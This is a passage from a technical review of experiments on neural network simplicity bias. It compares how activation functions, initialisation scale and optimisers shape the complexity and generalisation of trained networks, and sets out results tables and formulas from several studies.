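Mingard and colleagues looked for the same effects in two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They trained tanh MLPs with layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 digits or 5,000 photographs, again stopping when the network first reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On both datasets, test error rose as they increased $\sigma_w$ or added layers. Both changes move tanh networks further into the chaotic regime, where random networks compute more complex functions.

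Test error doesn't measure complexity, so these results support the second proposition only indirectly. Large initial weights might have harmed the networks in some other way. The evidence for MNIST is more direct. Mingard and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on 1,000 digits and measured the critical sample ratio of the resulting functions on 1,000 other digits. They repeated this after corrupting 25% and 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex.

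The pattern was similar to that for seven-bit functions. The networks with the stronger simplicity bias did much better with the true labels, and their advantage shrank as the labels became more random. The preprint's appendix describes a different set-up for these experiments, with 10,000 training images, 100 test images and only two classes, so it is unclear which set-up produced each result.

Mingard and colleagues could not calculate a predicted distribution for images. That would require a list of functions that nearly match the correct labels at each level of complexity, and there are far too many possible labellings to search. The quantitative prediction has therefore been tested only on functions of a few bits. For images, they argue from the resemblance between the plots.

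### A ranking and a predicted distribution

Mingard and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence than Teney and colleagues'. Teney and colleagues predict only an order, and with a handful of activation functions and weight sizes, an order can be correct for several reasons. Mingard and colleagues predict a whole distribution for each combination of target, training set size and initialisation scale, so their prediction has many more chances to fail.

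Unlike $g(c)$, their formula includes the effect of the training data. With few examples, the prior largely determines trained complexity. As the number of examples $m$ grows, functions that disagree with the target become exponentially less likely to fit them, until the prior hardly matters. The same should happen in the picture experiments, where the activation function's influence has to disappear as the share of pixels used for training approaches 100%. Teney and colleagues used two shares but did not report how the correlation's strength changed between them.

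The formula also does not require a single preferred complexity. At $\sigma_w=1$ the prior over complexity is nearly flat, so there is no characteristic value $c$ for training to preserve, and the trained network's complexity comes mainly from the target. At $\sigma_w=8$ the prior is concentrated at high complexity, and trained networks stay complex even when the target is simple. For seven-bit functions, it is therefore more accurate to say that the distribution over complexity carries over from initialisation than that a single value does.

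However, nobody could use the formula to forecast the complexity of a real network, because its second factor requires the correct answer for every possible input, which is unknown when a network needs training. Teney and colleagues' ranking needs only untrained networks. It also covers different activation functions, whereas Mingard and colleagues mainly compare two weight scales of one tanh architecture. They chose $\sigma_w=8$ to weaken the simplicity bias and describe it as an artificial setting.

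ReLU networks could provide the most useful comparison between the two accounts. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the prior of ReLU networks barely changes with $\sigma_w$, so their formula predicts nearly the same trained complexity at every scale. The trained complexity of Teney and colleagues' ReLU networks varied more than this on the photograph. Either the optimiser fitted the pixels better from some starting points than from others, in which case the formula doesn't apply, or SGD sometimes departs from the prior. Comparing only networks that fitted all their training pixels would help to decide between these explanations.

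Both sets of experiments also leave the cause uncertain. At $\sigma_w=8$ a network has a prior that favours complex functions, but it also starts training from a complex function, and Mingard and colleagues note that such networks never reached simple functions during training. They stopped each run as soon as the network fitted its examples, which gave any influence of the starting function little time to fade. A good match between prediction and outcome could therefore arise because the prior governs training or because networks stay close to where they started.

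## Does a network generalise better when its preferred complexity matches the task?

If the third proposition is right, test accuracy should peak at some preferred complexity, which should be higher for more complex tasks. To test this, researchers have to change the preferred complexity while keeping the rest of the network the same. Teney and colleagues first did this with a prefactor, and later replaced the activation function with one learned for the task.

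### Sums with a repeating answer

Their first task is a yes-or-no question about a list of integers between 0 and 15. The answer is yes if the remainder after dividing their sum by $M$ is at most $M/2$:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \big(\sum_i x_i\big) \bmod M \,\le\, M/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $M=10$, the answer is yes for sums from 0 to 5, no from 6 to 9, yes again from 10 to 15, and so on. A smaller $M$ makes the answer switch more often. The sums run from 0 to 30, so the pattern repeats about three times for $M=10$, more than four times for $M=7$ and nearly eight times for $M=4$. Teney and colleagues used these three values of $M$ to create three versions of the task with increasing frequency.

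Teney and colleagues trained MLPs with four layers of 128 neurons for 3,000 steps, using five seeds. ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly for every version of the task, but they generalised only on the version with the lowest frequency, $M=10$. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned all three versions with the right prefactor. For the Gaussian networks, they fitted a quadratic curve to accuracy against prefactor, and the curve's peak moved to larger prefactors as the task's frequency increased.

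The third proposition predicts this pattern, and the order of the three targets was clear before any training. But the test is small. Three peaks in random order would come out in the predicted order one time in six, and Teney and colleagues show the fitted curves for only one activation function. They also found that some activation functions failed at every prefactor, so they conclude that matching complexity is not enough for good generalisation.

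One reason may be that the task is periodic as well as complex. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, studied a related task, in which a network adds up $m$ integers between 0 and $p-1$ and outputs the remainder of the sum $S$ after division by $p$. They proved that two sine neurons are enough, however many integers there are. One neuron can compute $\sin(2\pi S/p)$ and the other, with a bias of $\pi/2$, can compute $\cos(2\pi S/p)$. The output layer then gives each possible answer $\ell$ the score

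$$\cos\frac{2\pi \ell}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi S}{p}+\sin\frac{2\pi \ell}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi S}{p}=\cos\frac{2\pi(S-\ell)}{p},$$

which is highest when $\ell$ is the correct remainder.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons for the same task. For 100 integers and $p=10$ that is only eight neurons, so a ReLU network of ordinary width would not be short of neurons. Huang and Li's experiments are more telling, because sine networks generalised better than ReLU networks of the same size. The sine networks also stayed almost perfect on lists much longer than those in training, where ReLU networks did no better than guessing.

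A sine network may therefore do well on sums of this kind because it repeats like the target, a property that a complexity score doesn't measure. Periodicity can't explain all of the earlier result, though, because the networks whose peak moved used a Gaussian activation function, which is a single bump that doesn't repeat.

### Colour and digit

A network that prefers simple functions may fit its training data with a simple feature that happens to go with the right answer, and then fail when that feature is no longer informative. This is called shortcut learning. Teney and colleagues tested it with handwritten digits, adding a band of uniform grey, which they call the colour, to each image. The target was a number between 0 and 1 proportional to the digit. The colour also followed the target, except in 3% of training images, where it was random. A network could do well in training by reading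 the colour, which takes only a linear function, or by recognising the digit, which takes a more complex one.

They trained two-layer MLPs of width 64 and tested which feature each network relied on, using one test set where only the colour correlated with the target and another where only the digit did. For tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, raising the prefactor increased the LZ complexity of the untrained networks. Networks with small prefactors relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate prefactor and fell at larger ones, most steeply for sine networks, whose initial complexity also rose fastest.

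Teney and colleagues explain the peak as the point where the preferred complexity matches the complexity of recognising digits. But they did not measure how complex the digit-recognising function is, so their only evidence for the match is the peak itself. They also compared complexity before training with accuracy after it and did not report the complexity of the trained networks, so the experiment does not show whether the networks that used the digit had learned more complex functions.

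Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error, and Teney and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level of guessing. But with ten evenly spaced targets, a network that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.72, and one that relies only on the colour scores about 0.64 when the colour is random. Accuracy on the digit could therefore rise by about 0.08 if a network switched from using the colour to always answering 0.5, without recognising any digits.

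### Learning an activation function for each task

A prefactor can only stretch or squeeze an existing activation function. Teney and colleagues (2025) instead learned the function's whole shape from data. They represented it as a spline, a chain of straight segments connecting about 50 points evenly spaced from −5 to 5. Depending on the heights of the points, the spline can form a smooth curve, a wave or a series of sudden jumps.

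Two nested loops find the heights:

1. The inner loop starts from new random weights and trains a network on part of the data, with the activation function held fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the trained network's loss on a different part of the data, and adjusts the heights to reduce it.
3. The process repeats with new weights and a new split of the data, so that the activation function does not become tailored to one particular network.

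Teney and colleagues then freeze the activation function and train new networks with it as usual. The procedure never uses a complexity score. They measure the trained networks' complexity only afterwards, using total variation.

**Image classification.** The experiments used MLPs and four standard image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very close to GELU. When it started from a flat line, it found functions shaped like short bursts of a wave, which worked about as well as ReLU. Accuracy was not clearly related to complexity. These results support the claim that ReLU suits these tasks, but they are weaker evidence that low complexity is the reason, since very different activation functions did about as well.

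**Regression.** They then trained networks on the same images to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, and rounded the output to the nearest class. This makes the target more irregular, because the numbers for classes like "ship" or "frog" are arbitrary. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks with four hidden layers.

| Dataset | ReLU | Activation learned on the same dataset | Activation learned on all four datasets |
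|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7 | 79.7 | 76.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| SVHN | 42.9 | 54.1 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 17.4 |

The learned activation functions were more irregular than those learned for classification, and networks that used them computed more complex functions than ReLU networks did. More complex networks also tended to be more accurate. But a network that comes closer to an irregular target must become more irregular itself, so we would expect this correlation even if the learned activation functions had helped in some other way, for instance by making the training data easier to fit.

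In a control experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a network with one hidden layer reached 53.1% accuracy with ReLU and 57.2% with an activation function learned to improve generalisation. When Teney and colleagues instead chose the activation function to reduce the training loss, accuracy was still 56.7%, which suggests that most of the gain did not depend on selecting for generalisation.

They also used 16 real datasets arranged in rows and columns. Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on this type of data. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether a price is above 10, so its output can change abruptly. Ordinary ReLU networks were generally worse than trees on these datasets too. Learned activation functions closed the gap, as did tanh with a prefactor tuned on held-out data. The best networks applied a separate learned function to each column before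 the first layer, and sometimes beat the trees.

The most accurate networks had low complexity on some of these datasets and high complexity on others, and ReLU did comparatively well where low complexity was best. This fits the third proposition better than a general advantage for complex networks would. The success of tuning a single prefactor also points to complexity, since a prefactor changes little else about the function's shape. However, the complexity scores again come from trained networks, and the separate functions for each column gave the network the sharp, single-column boundaries of a decision tree, which is a match in the kind of function as well as in its complexity.

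Teney and colleagues give further evidence that the architecture is responsible. They changed the weights of trained networks in random directions. On a dataset of electricity prices, altered versions of the most accurate network were much more complex than the trained network itself, and more complex than altered versions of the less accurate networks. Complex functions therefore seem to be common in that architecture's weight space, at least near the trained weights.

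Teney and colleagues tested shortcut learning by training networks on images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with both halves indicating the correct class. ReLU networks used only the digit. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Teney and colleagues also learned one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph, and each shifted the network towards the intended half.

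The outer loop tuned the activation functions on held-out images in which only one half was informative. These images provided information about which feature to prefer that was missing from the training set. The effect also depends on stopping early, because with enough training the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler half again.

**Arithmetic and grokking.** The largest gains came on 22 tasks in which a network with one hidden layer combines two symbols by a fixed rule, such as addition modulo 27. ReLU networks often fit the training examples long before they do well on the test examples, a delay known as grokking, and some never do well. On addition modulo 27, the learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner and almost removed the delay. Across all 22 tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% test accuracy, compared with 54.0% for activation functions learned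 on a single task and 61.5% for one learned on all the tasks together.

For modular addition, the learned functions resembled sine waves whose frequency changed with the modulus. This fits Huang and Li's account at least as well as one based on complexity. Some of the faster networks lost test accuracy with further training, whereas ReLU networks that had learned a task kept theirs. Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

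### Equal complexity and different accuracy

Teney and colleagues found that, on SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy at the same level of complexity. This suggests that complexity does not account for most of what an activation function contributes. They conclude that their search improves aspects of the inductive bias that total variation does not measure.

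Results from transferring activation functions between tasks suggest the same conclusion. In the regression experiments, the function learned on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%, but the function learned on Fashion-MNIST did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) learned activation functions for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on eight more varied tasks, including copying a sequence, checking whether brackets balance and adding four-digit numbers. The functions often made learning much faster on their own task, but few of the benefits carried over to other tasks, and those that did were mostly between similar tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many functions did worse than the standard design on other tasks.

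These failures seem to have occurred because each function had captured something specific to its task, as the sine-like functions did for modular addition. Preferred complexity could explain some of the failures, because the tasks may need different levels of it, but it would be surprising if the eight tasks needed levels so far apart that hardly any function worked for two of them.

### Large image models

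Most of these experiments used small networks, but Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, worked with CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to connect images with text. They replaced ReLU in the convolutional versions with a function whose smoothness depends on a number $\beta$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off its corner, which they expected to strengthen the simplicity bias. They then trained the models further on particular image datasets.

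The table gives results for ResNet-50, the smaller of the two convolutional networks tested. The second row is an average over the standard CIFAR-10 test images and two newer sets. iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals, some from new locations, and is scored by F1, which penalises both missed animals and false identifications. The attack uses the network's gradients to find small changes to an image that cause mistakes.

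| | $\beta=1$ (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, three test sets (%) | 90.7 | 91.0 | 91.8 | **92.1** |
| iWildCam (F1, %) | 34.9 | **36.6** | 36.5 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and so on (%) | 79.7 | 79.5 | **81.3** | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (%) | **41.2** | 40.7 | 28.1 | 26.6 |

The best setting differs from test to test, which agrees with the finding that no single simplicity bias is best for every task. The study disagrees only slightly with Teney and colleagues about ReLU. They considered it close to ideal for classifying images, but their own search also ended at a smoothed ReLU when it started from ReLU.

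It is less clear whether $\beta$ changed complexity in the sense of neural redshift. Total variation hardly changed. Chang and colleagues argue that this measure is too blunt for large models, and instead compare how strongly a network responds to coarse and to fine detail in an image. By that comparison, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.7 shifted ResNet-50 towards coarse detail, raising the ratio from 1.59 to 2.39. However, Teney and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper against confusing frequencies in an image with frequencies in the function that classifies it. High frequencies in an image are sharp edges, while high frequencies in the function mean that similar images often get different labels, so a network could depend on fine texture and still give similar images similar labels.

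The results under attack are a particular problem for the third proposition. Slightly altering a photograph doesn't change its correct label, so the target function is the same, yet the best activation changed from the smoothest in the table to the sharpest. Matching the target's complexity can't explain that change. Chang and colleagues suggest that resisting attacks takes a more complex boundary between classes than classifying natural images does, which would make the useful level of complexity depend on the test images as well as on the target.

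The attack may also have worked better on smoother networks because it relies on gradients, which are more informative for smoother functions. Results from a second type of CLIP model, a transformer, give this some support. Chang and colleagues adjusted its bias by rescaling its layer normalisation. A scale of 1.5, which should make the model more complex, raised accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 32.5% but lowered accuracy under an attack that does not use gradients from 92.6% to 90.6%.

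All of these models had been trained extensively before anyone changed $\beta$ or the scale. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether complexity at random initialisation matters, because it only adjusts trained networks. Some of the differences in its results are also small enough to be noise. On iWildCam photographs from new locations, for example, the transformer scored 26.6 at scales of both 0.9 and 1.2, and 24.7 at its original setting in between.

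### What a prefactor does to training

Large initial weights can make a network hard to train. Teney and colleagues used a prefactor instead because they expected it to imitate larger weights without side effects on optimisation. This is only partly true. Suppose a neuron with weight $w$ and prefactor $\alpha$ computes $\phi(\alpha w x)$. It behaves like an ordinary neuron with weight $v=\alpha w$. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, changes each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate $\eta$ and only slightly on the size of the gradient. Roughly, then,

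$$\Delta w \approx \eta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta v \approx \alpha\,\eta .$$

At the learning rate of 0.001 used for the modular sums, a prefactor of 10 makes the effective weight $v$ move in steps of about 0.01. Steps that large can prevent a network from settling on a good solution, so the fall in accuracy at large prefactors could come from poor optimisation, an excessive preference for complex functions, or both.

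In the experiments on tables, Teney and colleagues divided the learning rate of the tanh networks by $\alpha$. They trained these networks with RMSprop, which adjusts step sizes much as Adam does, so the division roughly cancels the effect. They mention no such correction for the modular sums or the coloured digits.

The side effect explains less convincingly why the peak moves between the three modular sums. At each prefactor, all three had the same learning rate and number of steps, so larger steps alone should have hurt them similarly. The high-frequency versions may still have needed faster learning to finish within 3,000 steps. Training accuracy at each prefactor would help settle this, because if a network fits its training data perfectly but fails on the test data, the problem is generalisation rather than fitting.

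### Choosing an architecture in advance

In all these experiments, researchers found the best network by training many candidates and comparing their accuracy. Teney and colleagues tried a range of prefactors, and they found their learned activation functions through a search that repeatedly trains networks and checks them on held-out data. The researchers later used complexity to explain why some candidates had done better.

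Other searches for activation functions work the same way. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, used language models to propose activation functions as Python code, and scored each candidate by the error of small networks on inputs outside the range of their training data. One of the results was GELU with a ripple near zero:

$$\text{GELU}(x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right).$$

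On CLRS-30, a benchmark that tests whether networks can carry out standard algorithms on larger problems than they were trained on, this function scored 0.887, compared with 0.862 for ReLU. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same, at about 95%. Another candidate had a much lower error in the search but did worse than ReLU on CIFAR-10, CLRS-30 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. So even measured accuracy on small problems did not reliably predict which activation function would work best on larger ones. Vitvitskyi and colleagues did not report the complexity of any of these networks at initialisation.

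The results on modular sums come closest to having been predicted in advance. The third proposition implied that versions of the task with higher frequencies would need larger prefactors, and for Gaussian networks they did. But it implied only the direction of the change, not the best prefactor for $M=7$ or which activation functions would fail at every prefactor.

To select an architecture for a new task, one would need to estimate the target's complexity from labelled examples alone, which is difficult because a few wrong labels can make a simple target look complex. One would also need to know the function $g$, which relates preferred complexity to complexity after training and is unknown. Teney and colleagues say that predicting before training which architecture suits a dataset would be extremely useful, and list it among the open questions. None of these studies includes a direct test,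 which would score several untrained architectures, estimate the target's complexity from the training set, and commit to one architecture before training any of them. The test would then compare that architecture's accuracy with that of the one chosen in the usual way, by training them all.

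## Does the starting function cause the result, and how long does its influence last?

A complexity score taken before training could help people choose an architecture even if the starting function had no effect on the outcome. Whether it has an effect matters when a network starts from a function that its architecture would not typically produce at random initialisation, for example when someone retrains a network that has already learned something else. Ramasinghe and colleagues hold that the frequencies present at the start directly shape the solution. Teney and colleagues reply that the architecture is a common cause of both the starting function and the trained one.

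Experiments with ordinary random initialisation can't show whether the starting function causes the result, because the architecture could shape both. Ramasinghe and colleagues fitted networks to eight points from a sum of two low-frequency waves. Deeper networks with Gaussian or sine activations started with more high frequencies and ended with more erratic curves, while ReLU networks stayed smooth at every depth. Either explanation fits these results. The two predict different outcomes only when a network starts from a function that its architecture rarely produces.

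### A ReLU network that starts with a fast wave

Ramasinghe and colleagues created such a start by training a ReLU network on a fast wave, $\sin(10\pi x)$. They then retrained it on points taken at one-unit intervals from a slow wave, $\sin(\pi x)$. They say that the lowest-frequency curve through these points is the slow wave, which is true unless the points fall where the wave crosses zero. They compared this network with three others.

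| Network | Frequencies at the start | Function after training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, standard random weights | Low | The slow wave |
| ReLU, pretrained on the fast wave | A spike at 5 cycles per unit | The slow wave plus the fast one |
| Gaussian, standard random weights | Some high | A rough curve |
| Gaussian, small random weights | Low | The slow wave |

The results from the Gaussian networks fit both accounts, because smaller weights also lower a Gaussian network's preferred complexity. The ReLU networks are better evidence, since they share an architecture but computed different functions at the start. Ramasinghe and colleagues explain the result by spectral bias. Gradient descent quickly adds the missing low frequency, which brings the training error to zero and leaves no error to drive the removal of the fast wave.

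The choice of waves makes this outcome especially likely. The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between one training point and the next, so it has the same value at all of them, and gradient descent can fit the data without removing it. With several training points per fast cycle, the leftover wave would produce errors, and the network would have to remove it to fit the data. The experiment therefore shows that a starting function can cause part of the result, but in a case where the unwanted part can't be detected from the training data.

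Xu had described a similar effect for large random weights. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, a neuron with input weight $w$ contributes to frequency $k$ in proportion to

$$e^{-|\pi k/2w|}.$$

At $k=10$ this factor is about 0.00000015 for $w=1$ and 0.04 for $w=5$. The training points determine only the frequencies up to a limit, and gradient descent does not push the higher ones in any particular direction. High frequencies that start small stay small, while large initial weights can leave strong, erratic ones. But larger weights also raise a tanh network's preferred complexity, so this effect fits the common-cause account too.

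### Image networks that first learn random labels

Researchers knew before this dispute that a bad start could still affect a network after training on real images. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained four standard image networks on random labels and then on the true ones. Plain SGD fitted the true labels perfectly but gave poor test accuracy. With regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or randomly cropped and flipped training images, SGD overcame the bad start.

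Ramasinghe and colleagues tested the same idea with nine image networks and three datasets. They could not extend the fast wave directly to images, because a product of sine waves over thousands of pixel values is close to zero almost everywhere. Instead, they put high frequencies into the starting function by first training the networks on random labels. Every network reached 100% training accuracy from both kinds of start, but all had lower test accuracy after learning random labels.

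| Dataset | Smallest fall in test accuracy (%) | Largest fall in test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, 86.7 to 80.9 | ConvMixer, 86.7 to 49.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | SENet, 58.6 to 51.6 | ConvMixer, 61.2 to 26.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | SENet, 28.3 to 24.0 | DenseNet, 48.9 to 28.2 |

These falls show that the starting point matters, but they don't show that frequency is the reason. Learning random labels also changes the size of the weights and the features each layer computes, and any of these changes could hurt later training. Shuffling the weights within each layer before the second stage would help separate these effects, because it preserves the weights' sizes but destroys the features.

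*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) gives a reason why plain SGD stays at a solution that fits every training example with zero loss, whatever its test accuracy. SGD moves because of the average gradient and the random differences between batches, and both vanish at zero loss. Randomly disturbing the labels during training keeps the gradients from vanishing. The experiment started with a network that fitted the true labels but had only 48% test accuracy, because it had first memorised random labels. Training with label noise brought it within one percentage point of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reached from random weights.

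### Fine-tuning on slower waves

Teney and colleagues tested the causal claim by pretraining ReLU and tanh MLPs on high-frequency waves over two inputs, then fine-tuning them on lower-frequency waves with a different orientation. In some runs, they shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer before fine-tuning.

| Network | Early in fine-tuning | Early in fine-tuning, weights shuffled first |
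|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Some high frequencies remain | None remain |
| Tanh | Many more remain | Some remain |

With enough fine-tuning, the effect of pretraining disappeared. The difference between ReLU and tanh networks is consistent with the results of shuffling the weights of image-fitting networks. Fine-tuning quickly disturbs the precise arrangement of weights that a ReLU network's complexity depends on, but a tanh network's large weights can stay large for longer.

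Teney and colleagues conclude that this disproves the causal link, and suggest that the earlier experiments "were simply not run for long enough". Both claims are too strong. A temporary influence is still causal, and it determines the result if training stops before it fades. Longer training also may not remove the fast wave in the one-dimensional experiment, because the gradient vanishes once the ReLU network fits its points exactly. The two experiments may differ mainly in their data. If the fine-tuning points were dense enough for the old waves to cause training errors, fitting the new data would have removed those waves.

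The results support only the narrower conclusion that a ReLU network that starts with a complicated function does not keep it forever if fine-tuning continues. Teney and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not report the number of steps, the density of the training points or the complexity scores.

The experiment with shuffled tanh networks doesn't separate the two causes either, because these networks began fine-tuning with both a high preferred complexity and a complicated starting function. Shuffling destroys the pretrained function, but the weights remain large and produce another high-frequency function.

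### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

There is a case in which one can calculate how much of the result comes from the starting function. Suppose that gradient descent takes very small steps to reduce the squared error on $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct outputs $y_i$. The output at any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x,x_i)\,\big[f_t(x_i)-y_i\big].$$

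Here $f_t$ is the network's function at time $t$, and $K_t$ is the tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change that corrects the output at $x_i$ also changes the output at $x$. Ramasinghe and colleagues use a general form of this equation, which holds for networks of any width.

In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the kernel hardly changes. In the feature-learning regime, they move enough to change both what the neurons respond to and the kernel. A model with two weights, output $uv$ and kernel $u^2+v^2$ shows the difference. If $u=v=10$, raising the output from 100 to 101 increases each weight by only 0.5% and the kernel by 1%. If $u=v=0.1$, the same rise, from 0.01 to 1.01, makes each weight about ten times as large and the kernel about a hundred times as large. Large initial weights therefore push a network towards the lazy regime. Great width does too, because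 each of the many weights then has to move only slightly.

With a fixed kernel $K$, the equation has an exact solution. If the network ends up fitting its training data, then

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i,j}K(x,x_i)\,\big[\mathbf K^{-1}\big]_{ij}\,\big(y_j-f_0(x_j)\big),$$

where $\mathbf K$ is the table of kernel values between training points. The trained function is the starting function $f_0$ plus a correction. The correction cancels the errors of $f_0$ at the training points, and the kernel, which depends on the architecture and the weight scale, decides how it behaves between them.

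Both accounts of the correlation correspond to terms in this formula. Ramasinghe and colleagues are right about the first term, the starting function $f_0$, and the architecture that Teney and colleagues emphasise controls the second, the correction. The amount of data determines which term matters more. If a fast wave in $f_0$ has the same value at every training point, it stays in the learned function permanently. Denser data sample the wave at different values, so the correction removes it. Ramasinghe and colleagues cite proofs that, in the extreme case of shallow, infinitely wide ReLU networks, training fits the data while changing the initial frequencies as little as possible.

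The formula also suggests a cleaner test, which is to train the difference $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the list of initial weights. This difference is zero everywhere at the start, although the weights and the architecture are unchanged. If tanh networks with large weights still learned rough functions when trained this way, the starting function could not be the reason for the roughness.

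Practical networks usually learn features to some extent, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to them. A changing kernel gives training more opportunity to overwrite the starting function, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The image networks that had memorised random labels had to change most of their predictions to fit the true labels, and they still generalised badly.

### Initialisation scale in an image network

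Das and colleagues asked how long the effect of the initialisation scale lasts in more realistic training. They trained ResNet-9 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 10,000 each for validation and testing. ResNet-9 is a nine-layer convolutional network with residual connections and batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of images.

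They varied $\sigma_w$ from 0.1 to 2.5 in 25 steps and combined each value with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, training 6,250 networks in all. Each network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually decreased. They took each network's test accuracy from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. They measured initialisation memory as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst values of $\sigma_w$.

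For plain SGD with a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at $\sigma_w=0.1$ to 58.6% at $\sigma_w=2.5$, a gap of 26.4 percentage points, even though average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. The gap was 4.3 points for Adam and similarly small for AdamW, which adds weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), and for Muon, a recent optimiser. With a batch size of 16, the gap was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam. SGD networks that began with larger weights ended with larger weights, whereas the other three optimisers brought the weights to a similar overall size whatever their initial size.

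How the epoch was chosen doesn't explain this contrast. At small batch sizes, Adam's best validation loss often came after only about six epochs, before the network had fitted its training data. But after all 300 epochs at a batch size of 128, Adam's validation accuracy was still 88.5% at the smallest scale and 86.3% at the largest, compared with 85.6% and 61.2% for SGD.

Longer training did not help SGD. After 5,000 epochs with a constant learning rate, the gap was still about 26 points at a batch size of 128 and 21.9 points at 16, though these runs used a single seed. Changes to the training recipe did much more:

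| SGD recipe, batch size 128 | Gap between scales (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.001 | 17.4 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.01 | 0.3 |

Das and colleagues tested a standard, well-tuned recipe at only two scales, $\sigma_w=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=2.5$, and it reached 94.2% at both. The recipe used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), randomly altered images and a weight penalty ($L_2$ regularisation), which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. At a batch size of 16, the recipe was unstable for some seeds, which they attribute to the large learning rate.

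By itself, randomly altering the images only reduced SGD's gap from 26.5 to 18.9 points at a learning rate of 0.001. Also replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation reduced it to 15.2. Much deeper networks had gaps of 20 to 24 points, but at large scales, those with 56 and 110 layers failed to fit even their training data, so their low test accuracy reflects difficulty in training as well as poor generalisation.

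### The proposed forgetting clocks

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how long a start should matter. They propose a different clock for each process that can erase it:

$$T_{\text{SGD}}=\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2,\qquad T_{L_2}=\lambda\sum_k\eta_k,\qquad T_{\text{adapt}}=\sum_k\eta_k.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $b$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight penalty. The first clock is for the randomness of SGD, the second for the penalty, and the third for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

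The reasoning comes from the model with two weights and output $uv$. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The slope for $u$ is then $gv$ and the slope for $v$ is $gu$. With infinitely small steps, the quantity $D=u^2-v^2$ never changes, because

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=2u(-gv)-2v(-gu)=0.$$

If the target output is 1 and training starts at $u=1$, $v=6$, then $D$ stays at $-35$ throughout training. The weights end near $u=0.17$, $v=5.92$ rather than at the balanced solution $u=v=1$, which computes the same function. The final weights therefore still depend on where training started.

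Each process removes this trace at a different rate:

- **Finite steps.** An SGD step of size $\eta$ multiplies $D$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$, so the change depends on the square of the learning rate. Differences between batches keep $g$ from settling at zero, and their variance is proportional to $1/b$.
- **A weight penalty.** This shrinks both weights steadily, and $D$ decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$.
- **Adaptive steps.** Adam multiplies the two slopes by different factors, so the terms that cancelled above no longer do so. $D$ can then change in proportion to $\eta$ itself, which is much faster when $\eta$ is small.

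The SGD clock orders the runs without a weight penalty almost correctly. The values below are calculated with a constant learning rate, as are Das and colleagues' own estimates.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
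| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
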